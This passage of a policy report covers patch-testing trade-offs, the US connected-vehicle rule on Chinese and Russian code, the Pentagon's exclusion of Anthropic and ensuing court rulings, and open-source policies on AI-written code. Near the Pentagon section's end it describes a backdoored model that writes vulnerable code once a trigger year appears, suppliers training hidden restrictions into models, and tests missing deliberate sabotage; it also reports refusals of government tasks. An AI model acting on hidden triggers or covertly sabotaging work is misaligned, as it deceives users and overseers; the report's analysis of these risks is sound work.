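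Opponents can reply that AI is a component found in every sector, more like electricity cable than the electricity industry. A sector that included every firm using a model would be too broad to plan for. One limited to the largest developers would add little, because these firms are probably already in the information technology sector and big enough for the CIRCIA proposal to cover them. Some laws already require such developers to report serious incidents. Another worry is that closer ties with the government could bring heavier control over developers, or give the largest of them privileged access to officials and threat intelligence.

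The evidence from the existing sectors favours the opponents. Designation alone does not oblige a company to meet any security standard, and it has not kept every sector's plan up to date. Electricity companies must meet standards because Congress passed a law with penalties. Legislators who want AI developers to protect their models can write that duty into law without first deciding whether AI is a sector.

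### Is faster patching the answer?

For an operator, the drawback of a quick repair is that the patch may itself break something. Testing a patch first lowers that risk but leaves the flaw open for longer. Testing is worth the wait when

Δ*q* × *O* > *h* × *t* × *B*

where Δ*q* is how much testing reduces the chance that the patch causes an outage, *O* is the cost of the outage, *h* is the daily chance of a successful attack, *t* is the number of days the testing takes, and *B* is the cost of a breach.

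In a hypothetical example, three days of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes an outage from 3 to 1 percent. For a utility's billing website, an outage costs $100,000, a breach costs $1 million, and the daily chance of an attack is 2 percent. Testing saves an expected $2,000 in outage losses but adds $60,000 in expected breach losses, so the utility should patch at once. For a pump controller that nobody can reach from the internet, an outage costs $2 million, a breach costs $5 million, and the daily chance of an attack is 0.01 percent. Testing then saves an expected $40,000 and adds only $1,500 in expected breach losses, so the utility should test first.

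AI raises *h* for both machines, but not necessarily enough to change the answer for the controller. CISA's directive follows similar reasoning in taking account of whether a machine is exposed. Copying only the three-day deadline into a rule for utilities would be a mistake, because a pump controller may have to stop for an update, and a utility may have no spare to test on.

A run of technology failures in November 2026 drew more attention to the danger of bad patches. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's network fault grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. An internal NSA network for classified information went offline on 17 November.

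Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA failure to patching, telling Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP alert and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had failed during "scheduled routine maintenance". The accounts are compatible, since maintenance often includes installing patches. But BOD 26-04 can't have caused the failure, because it exempts national security systems.

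Nobody has established a similar link for the other failures. The government and the companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, said there was no evidence that the disruptions were connected or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The company did not say what the fix was for, so its outage is weak evidence about security patches. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) treats the whole series as a reliability problem rather than a series of attacks.

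One official statement about one network is not a good reason to patch more slowly. Many organisations installed the PHP update, and there is no count of how many had an outage or avoided a break-in. The episode does show that patching quickly can cause outages, and a rule should allow for that. A first patch can also be incomplete. In November PHP had to release another one for a flaw known as PHP2Shell, along with fixes for other critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, so an operator that met every deadline for the first patch would still have been vulnerable.

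Deadlines for operators also don't address the shortage of patches that Glasswing exposed. In May, 455 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. More money and engineers for open-source projects would help, and AI may come to write more of the patches. But Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

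Operators can take precautions that work against flaws nobody has found yet. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second login factor and detailed logs, because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. A small utility may gain more from disconnecting its controllers from the internet than from rushing to install every update. BOD 26-04 can also give federal agencies more time to patch a machine if they take it off the internet.

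## The US connected-vehicle rule: regulating where code comes from

Patching deadlines depend on a supplier wanting to protect its customers. The US Department of Commerce's connected-vehicle rule addresses the risk that a supplier's own government might order it to harm its customers. The rule bans connectivity and automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it.

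The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025, under President Biden, and the Trump administration has kept it. The bureau's official overview, *Connected Vehicles*, lists three bans.

| Ban | Starts |
|---|---|
| Sale of connected cars by manufacturers linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of connected cars containing Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
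| Import of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Under the first ban, a Chinese-owned carmaker needs special permission to sell a new connected car in the United States even if Americans wrote all the car's software. The rule does not affect cars already on the road.

### A supplier that cannot refuse

A new car records where it goes and may have cameras and microphones. Its communications unit can send this data to the manufacturer and receives software updates. The US government fears that China or Russia could use this access to collect data on drivers, military fleets and infrastructure, or to disable many cars at once and block major roads.

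The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which contains the rule and the reasons for it, bases this fear mainly on Chinese law. Chinese companies must help the security services on request, and the state often forbids them to disclose the request. They must also report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the authorities before patching them. By obeying the law, a Chinese supplier could therefore give its government a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in American cars.

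One commenter on the draft rule called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason to avoid such a provocation. The bureau conceded that many of the risks lie in the future but said it wanted to act before anyone exploited them. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American infrastructure networks, and Russia's attack through SolarWinds.

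Both cases are good evidence of hostile intent and skill, but weaker evidence for regulating origin, because neither attacker was the supplier. SolarWinds is an American company, so its software would have passed a test of origin. The bureau also cites a review of electronics sold with malware already installed, and preinstalled malware is closer to the danger the bureau describes.

The case for regulating code by its origin is stronger for AI than for ordinary code. The bureau notes that a carmaker buying an automated-driving system probably doesn't know everything the system learned from, and that nobody can point to a single line of code that determines how it reacts to a given scene. If inspection can't rule out a backdoor, it matters more who had the chance to insert one.

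### Which cars and which software

The rule applies to vehicles that can communicate wirelessly and are built mainly for public roads, including almost any new car and some motorcycles. It excludes vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds, including most trucks and buses. The bureau called the risks from commercial vehicles "grave" but planned a separate rule for them because their supply chains are more complicated. The rule normally covers a waterworks' new pickup truck but not its heavy trucks or pump controllers.

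The rule covers only two of a car's systems, the vehicle connectivity system and the automated driving system. The legal text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), defines a vehicle connectivity system as one that handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The definition excludes equipment that only senses the surroundings, such as radar, or only receives signals, such as satellite navigation. An automated driving system is one that can perform the entire driving task for a sustained period. Driver assistance that keeps a car in its lane while a person remains in charge does not qualify, even if it relies on a neural network from China.

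"Covered software" is software that runs on the main processor of one of these systems and directly enables its function, including applications, the operating system and the middleware that connects them. A non-American must also have some interest in the software, such as ownership, a licence or a maintenance contract, because the emergency-powers law behind the rule covers only property with a foreign interest. The draft rule had covered software that "supports" the two systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, said this was confusing and suggested "directly enables", which the bureau adopted.

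### What makes software Chinese

The bans apply to software that a person or company linked to China or Russia "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied". A company has such a link if its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration is in either country. A company based elsewhere also has one if Chinese or Russian interests have the power to control it, even if they have never used that power. Control can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share or an informal agreement. People count as linked if they act on either government's orders, or if they are citizens or residents of either country and are not American citizens or permanent residents.

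Under the rule, a company's software does not count as Chinese just because a Chinese citizen, such as an engineer at a Michigan firm, worked on it. Software from a Shanghai subsidiary does count, even if an American carmaker wholly owns the subsidiary, because Chinese law applies to it. The government drew this distinction because it is concerned with who can be pressured rather than who writes bad code.

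The rule sets no minimum amount of Chinese code, so a whole automated-driving suite counts as Chinese if one component comes from a Chinese company. The suppliers' association Mema had asked, "would the restrictions be applicable to a single line of code?" The bureau refused to set a threshold because it saw no workable way to measure the Chinese share, and because a firm could add harmless code until that share looked small. This is strict but sensible, since a backdoor may need only a few lines.

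### The declaration

A carmaker has to trace its covered software through its suppliers. If the software has a foreign interest but no banned link, the carmaker files a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells cars from each model year. The declaration identifies the cars and certifies that nobody linked to China or Russia made or supplied the software, that the carmaker investigated this, and that it can produce the evidence on request.

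That evidence must be enough to identify the author, time, component and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. The draft rule would have made carmakers submit a bill of materials, but many companies objected to handing over proprietary information. The final rule lets carmakers hold the records themselves. They must keep their main business records for ten years and correct a misleading declaration within 60 days of discovering the error.

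A software update doesn't by itself require a new declaration. That is reasonable if the software's origin hasn't changed, but an automated-driving system may behave quite differently after an update, and the declaration wouldn't show this.

The bureau may verify a declaration but doesn't have to. Carmakers may hire outside assessors but must do so only if an authorisation requires it. The system therefore depends mostly on self-attestation, as did the withdrawn form for federal software. The penalties are heavier, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. The bans apply only to companies that act "knowingly", which includes ignoring a high probability of a violation or deliberately avoiding the facts. A carmaker that asked careful questions and believed a convincing lie probably hasn't broken the rule.

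A company that can't comply may apply for a specific authorisation. It has to describe the banned link, explain how it would limit the foreign government's influence, and propose safeguards. The bureau aims to decide within 90 days and can require audits or changes to corporate governance. It does not publish its decisions. General authorisations require no application. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), they cover uses such as testing off public roads and temporary imports.

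### Old code, firmware and open source

Software components that existed before 17 March 2026 are exempt, as long as no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or alters them after that date. The bureau accepted that carmakers could not trace every contributor to code developed over many years. It also wanted to give carmakers time to take over code from Chinese suppliers.

In February 2026 the law firm Venable explained how to do this in *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China*. The Chinese supplier had to transfer the source code or the rights to it by the deadline. Venable advised the carmaker to keep proof of the transfer and proof that the supplier could no longer access or change the code.

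A transfer improves security by removing the supplier's power to send a malicious update, but it leaves in place anything already in the code. A backdoor that a Chinese engineer added in 2025 can stay in new American cars, and the new owner may be slower to find it than people who know the program well. The bureau could have required a security review of transferred code, although a review might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

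Firmware, the software that directly controls a hardware device, is also exempt from the software ban. The bureau agreed that it poses similar risks, but suppliers often design firmware together with the hardware, so banning it would have meant banning the hardware several years early. Until the hardware ban begins, a Chinese cellular modem can still come with Chinese firmware. That ban should close much of this gap.

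Open-source software is exempt if users can obtain, modify and redistribute all of its source code, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. The bureau declined to consider where contributors live, saying it was badly placed to judge them and would rely on the openness of the code to expose malicious changes. Openness sometimes does expose them, as it eventually did with the backdoor in XZ Utils.

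### Chinese AI models and the code they write

Chinese companies publish some of the best AI models that anyone can download. Most such models are "open-weight", meaning that the developer publishes the weights but not all the training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the words "in its entirety" to the definition of open-source software to exclude models whose developers withhold source code or training data.

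A model that loses that exemption is banned only if it runs in the car and directly enables connectivity or automated driving. A Chinese model that steers the car would normally be covered, but one that only chooses music probably would not. A model on a remote server is probably outside the rule too, because the bureau left cloud infrastructure for possible later regulation. This is odd, since a remote model might receive the kind of data the government wants to protect.

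Another uncertainty is whether the exemption for old software covers AI models. If a Chinese developer released a model in 2025 and never touched the carmaker's copy again, that copy looks exempt as an old component under the rule's wording. But the bureau's explanation refers to old "source code", and a model's weights are not source code. It is also unclear whether a Chinese model becomes American once an American company has retrained it, though the lack of any minimum threshold suggests that it remains Chinese.

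The rule does not specify whether its bans cover code generated by a Chinese model. An engineer in Detroit might use such a model to write part of a car's communications software, then review the code and add it to the product. The rule could be read to mean that the engineer's company developed the code using the model as a tool, or that the Chinese company behind the model helped design it. The first reading fits the text better, because the bans depend on who made or supplied the software, and the Chinese company may not know that the code exists.

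In the official example closest to AI-generated code, an American company writes software for cars using a foreign company's software development kit, a set of ready-made code and tools for building programs. According to the bureau, the software keeps a foreign interest because future updates will need the kit. But a foreign interest only requires the carmaker to file a declaration, or to seek an authorisation if a banned link exists. In the example, the bureau doesn't say whether a Chinese kit would make the American company's software Chinese. Generated code also differs because an engineer can usually update it without the model that wrote it.

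A carmaker could ask the bureau for an advisory opinion, and the bureau could settle the point for everyone by publishing one. A rule against code from Chinese models would be easy enough to write, but enforcing it would depend on carmakers' records, which may list only the engineer and not the model that wrote the code.

### New owners, new factories and licences

Carmakers mostly accepted the rule's aim. In its *Statement on Commerce Connected Vehicles Final Rule*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said the rule struck "a good balance" but warned that the supply chain would take time to change. Complying has been harder. MEMA pointed out that suppliers develop software in global teams, and a carmaker may not know whom its supplier's subcontractors employ.

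Suppliers may also refuse to show a carmaker their confidential records, so the rule lets them send those records directly to the bureau if it asks. This protects trade secrets, but it means a carmaker may sign a declaration about code whose records it has never seen. The bureau refused to exempt suppliers from allied countries for a related reason, citing "interconnected but opaque supply chains" in which those suppliers may themselves buy from China.

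AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how several companies responded. The table also includes the decision on Polestar, which came later in June.

| Company | Link to China | Response or result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Installs American-developed software in the Lincoln Nautilus at a Chinese plant | Requested an authorisation |
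| General Motors | Builds the Buick Envision in China | Will move production to Kansas from 2028; would not say whether it had applied for an authorisation |
| Pirelli | Has a large Chinese shareholder | Italy limited the shareholder's board seats; Pirelli planned to make the affected product in the United States |
| Volvo | Geely, a Chinese company, owns a majority | Received an authorisation |
| Polestar | Geely owns a majority | The Commerce Department refused an authorisation |

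General Motors also told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. These changes concern where companies work and who controls them. Ford's problem, for example, was where the software was installed, although Ford says Americans developed it. On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still listed Ford among the companies that had asked for permission.

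Outsiders can't easily tell why the bureau treated Volvo and Polestar differently. Polestar builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*), and King (2026), in *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars*, considers that Volvo was in exactly the same position. Volvo may have offered better safeguards, but the public can't check because the bureau keeps its decisions secret. In August Polestar told its dealers that it still didn't know the reason for the difference, according to Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026).

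Some secrecy is justified because an application may describe a car's weaknesses. But the bureau could publish the general reasons for a refusal without revealing those weaknesses, and other companies would then know what to fix. The rule currently requires the bureau to give an applicant written reasons only when it decides an appeal.

Congress may make ownership matter more. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reports that a proposed law would set ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. An ownership percentage is easier to check than control, but cruder as a measure. A shareholder with 20 percent may have no influence, while several who hold 28 percent in total can block important decisions if they vote together.

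### What a clean declaration shows

An honest and accurate declaration shows that the carmaker looked for banned links in its covered software and found none. This is useful information about who could pressure its suppliers. The declaration does not show whether the software encrypts its messages, checks that updates are genuine or contains an exploitable flaw, and it does not rule out a corrupt employee or an intruder at an American supplier.

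The government replies that exposure to a hostile state is itself the risk, however good the code is today. Several commenters wanted the bureau to rely on an established standard for vehicle cybersecurity instead. The bureau answered that meeting the standard would count in an application for an authorisation but was not enough on its own. This is reasonable, because security standards mainly help a manufacturer keep outsiders out. They offer little protection against a manufacturer acting under a hostile state's orders, since it could pass every test and later send a malicious update.

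Whether a ban makes cars safer overall depends on how its benefits compare with any weakness in the replacement software. For one supplier, the expected yearly loss is roughly

*s* × *S* + *f* × *F*

where *s* is the chance that a hostile state uses the supplier for an attack, *S* is the loss if it does, *f* is the chance that someone else exploits an ordinary flaw, and *F* is the loss from that. A ban reduces *s*. It can increase *f* if the carmaker has to switch to a less capable supplier or maintain code it doesn't understand.

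In an invented example, using a Chinese supplier carries a 1 percent annual chance of a state attack costing $10 billion and a 4 percent chance of an ordinary attack costing $500 million, for an expected loss of $120 million a year. Switching to an American supplier cuts the chance of a state attack to 0.1 percent but doubles the chance of an ordinary attack to 8 percent. The expected loss falls to $50 million, so banning the Chinese supplier is worthwhile. If a state attack would cost only $1 billion, however, the ban does harm because it raises the expected loss from $30 million to $41 million.

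The government has published no estimates of this kind, and reliable ones may not exist, because calculating *s* would require a record of past state attacks on car fleets, and nobody has one. The government's case is strongest for systems that can stop or steer many cars at once, where *S* could be enormous. It is weaker for a component that could leak only a little data, especially if the best replacement is less secure.

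A regulator could require evidence of both origin and security, so the choice between them is partly artificial. The bureau can already do something like this when it grants an authorisation, by demanding audits, security standards and limits on foreign influence. It doesn't impose those conditions on a carmaker that files a clean declaration. As a result, a Chinese-owned company with an authorisation may have to prove more about the security of its software than an American company with no link to China.

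## The Pentagon and Anthropic: excluding a supplier

The connected-vehicle rule excludes suppliers that a hostile government could give orders to. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic, an American company with no such tie to a hostile government. The department feared that Anthropic itself might stop its Claude models from doing what the military wanted. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

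### From a contract dispute to a security risk

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire on it by itself.

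In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

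On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
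| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Information technology that agencies buy |
| What the government must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
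| Main procedural check | Written explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an urgent security need can delay |
| Court ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Congress wrote section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description.

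Lin also found that the department had broken its own procedures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

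The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is on the department's systems. The government then said its real concern was the next version, because Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic.

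### The appeals court's reasoning

Section 4713 sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2-1 majority that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered necessary and authorised.

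This reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. The relevant question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The statute's wording gives this reading some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs.

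The factual case looks weaker in the California record. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

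Even so, the department had a real problem, because a commander needs to know before an operation starts whether a system will do its job. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If his account is correct, Anthropic expected an arrangement that few armed forces would accept.

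The different statutes explain part of the courts' disagreement, but not their disagreement over free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin cited a filing in which the government said that the risk of secret changes existed whatever the contract allowed. She inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

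### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what members of Congress said the law was for.

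On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says the department skipped the advance notice the statute requires.

Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that the department could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government argued in California that stopping purchases would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules can restrict subcontractors. But the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf products, which may include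 much of what contractors buy from Anthropic, so the government's point has some force.

Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California ruling still protects Anthropic from the other designation, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

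### What counts as using Claude

Suppose a firm sells a maintenance agent that runs on Claude to an army base and to a town's waterworks. The firm's programmers also use Claude as a coding tool, and Claude wrote some of the agent's older code.

| Situation | Does the surviving exclusion cover it? | What the firm could truthfully certify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sells to the department directly | Yes | Nothing, because the firm is not involved |
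| Anthropic is the firm's subcontractor on a defence contract | Yes | That it has no such subcontract |
| The agent at the army base runs on Claude | Yes | After switching models, that the agent no longer sends requests to Claude |
| Programmers use Claude on the army's version | Disputed | That it has blocked Claude on the accounts and machines used for that contract |
| The agent at the waterworks runs on Claude | Almost certainly not | That it keeps this version separate from its defence work |
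| The army's version contains code that Claude wrote earlier | Probably not, but no published order settles it | At most, that its records show no such code |

Section 4713 lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The D.C. Circuit described the risk as the integration of Claude into the department's information systems by the department or its contractors. Both descriptions cover the agent at the army base but not the one at the waterworks. Hegseth's wider ban would have made the firm choose between Anthropic and the army. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised the ban.

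The coding tool is harder to classify. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, reported in April that the section 4713 label stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. A March memo from the department's chief information officer likewise applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defence industry.

But according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor for a specific project. On that reading, a contractor with a general licence could use Claude to write software even for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

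Those assurances concern the designation that Lin struck down, so a contractor can't safely rely on them under section 4713. The contractor can still make the same argument, though. A licence that a firm holds for all its work is arguably not a subcontract to do the department's work, and using Claude to write a program does not put Claude into the program.

The majority's concern applies less to code that Claude has already written, because Anthropic cannot change that code. The government's other theory, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, would be a reason to worry about it, since such a model could write backdoors. The department could settle the matter with a page of guidance. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help.

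A firm can check its subcontracts and search its current products for connections to Claude, although it must rely on suppliers to disclose what their components use. It can rarely prove that none of its existing code came from Claude, because AI-written code seldom has a record of its origin. An honest certificate would therefore describe how the firm searched and what it found.

Uncertainty makes the exclusion broader in practice than in law. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Before Lin first suspended the California designation in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to another company's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

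### Would the same reasoning cover other suppliers?

Lin observed that many companies selling IT to the military could hide unwanted functions in an update. Some of them have more control over their products than Anthropic has over Claude on military systems. A mapping company that updates its software over the internet and blocks it in certain countries could cut off a user overnight. Anthropic, by contrast, would have to train a new model, and the department would test it and decide when to install it.

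The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably does not allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier just because it can send updates. The majority also relied on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and on past restrictions, and the department must still find that no less intrusive measure would work. But if judges defer heavily to that finding, a supplier that enforces its own terms of use has little protection.

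A rival that accepts "all lawful uses" has the same technical power over its models as Anthropic has over its own. It could still train a hidden restriction into the next version, so its acceptance of the terms is only evidence of its intentions. The government can reasonably consider intentions when it decides whom to trust with a weapon system, as it does when it vets employees. The designation is much weaker evidence that the remaining suppliers' models are secure.

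### Safeguards short of exclusion

The easiest danger to prevent is a supplier switching off or altering a model during an operation. The department can run a fixed copy on machines the supplier cannot reach, and check before each use that the file matches the one it tested. Judging by the undisputed evidence in California, the way Claude was deployed on military systems already provided most of this protection. But a fixed copy doesn't improve, so the department eventually has to accept a new one.

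Each new version could bring new refusals. A contract could require Anthropic to disclose known restrictions and give notice of changes. The department could then put the same realistic requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers. It could also keep the old version and a second supplier's model available in case the new version refused an important request.

These tests would probably catch an ordinary change in how cautious a model is, but they could miss deliberate sabotage, because a model can behave well until a particular condition is met. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model wrote secure code until the year given in its prompt changed, then wrote code with vulnerabilities. The department has a legitimate reason to worry about such behaviour, but that reason applies to every developer whose model it cannot fully inspect.

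A contract could also rule out real-time approval by the supplier and guarantee continued service while the department moves to a replacement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a move. These terms would not settle whether Claude should control autonomous weapons. If Anthropic will not sell it for that purpose, the department can buy another model without finding that Anthropic is a security risk. The department could also write contracts that require its contractors to keep Claude out of their products, and specify whether the requirement covers coding tools and old code.

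## Bans on AI-written code, and whether anyone can tell

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic left contractors unsure whether they could keep code that Claude had already written. Under a ban on all AI-written code, the buyer would not need to know which model wrote the code, but would still have to distinguish AI-written code from human-written code. Sandelin writes that some national defence organisations have restricted or banned AI coding tools, but he names none. Most of the evidence on how such rules work comes from open-source projects, because they publish their rules and debate them in public.

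### Two bans

Gentoo is a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers assemble from many other projects' programs. Its *AI policy* (2024), which its council adopted that April, forbids contributing anything created with the help of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The council was worried about copyright, ethics and quality, but it may reconsider if someone shows that a particular tool raises none of these concerns. One person on Gentoo's mailing list thought the wording was too narrow, because other automatic generators could also flood the project with poor work, and wanted a definition of acceptable uses.

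NetBSD, a separate operating system, followed in May 2024. NetBSD's *misc/58260* (2024) quotes the rule, which presumes that code from a large language model is "tainted". Developers must not commit such code (add it to the project's official copy) without written approval from the core group that runs the project.

In NetBSD's rule, "tainted" is mainly about copyright. The rule also requires developers to check that the licence on other people's code allows NetBSD to distribute it. It could therefore exclude a secure function because a model wrote it, while allowing an insecure one whose human author owns the rights.

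Both bans depend on contributors' honesty. A NetBSD developer who commits someone else's code has to ask the author whether they wrote all of it themselves, and an author who used a chatbot can lie. Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, and the project still distributes software whose developers use AI. Excluding that software would be hard, because Gentoo runs on the Linux kernel, whose developers accept AI-written code.

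### Linux tries disclosure

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs most web servers, Android phones and much industrial equipment. Its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that a human must answer for every change and that contributors should disclose their use of AI. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

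The resulting policy, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to each AI-assisted change, naming the tool and the model version. By July the maintainers were arguing about it. Christian Brauner complained that the line gave software companies free advertising and proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM". Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the proposal in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who was deleting the lines before accepting changes.

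Others doubted that any tag could work. In the thread *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* on the Linux kernel mailing list, Vlastimil Babka wrote that a contributor can always deny using AI, and that even when the signs are obvious "there is no definite proof". Suspicion then falls on the people who disclose rather than those who lie, so fewer disclose. Laurent Pinchart replied that lying has consequences too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will be stricter with someone who has deceived them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the tag on the mailing list, saying it was already useful for many changes in his part of the kernel.

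By October, Levin had changed his mind about the disclosure policy he had written and proposed removing the tag for AI-assisted changes. About 10 percent of the 18,533 changes made during development of Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed the true share of AI-assisted changes was much higher. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and some left the tag out on purpose. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, dismissed the idea of forbidding particular tools, suggesting sarcastically that developers might as well give up compilers too.

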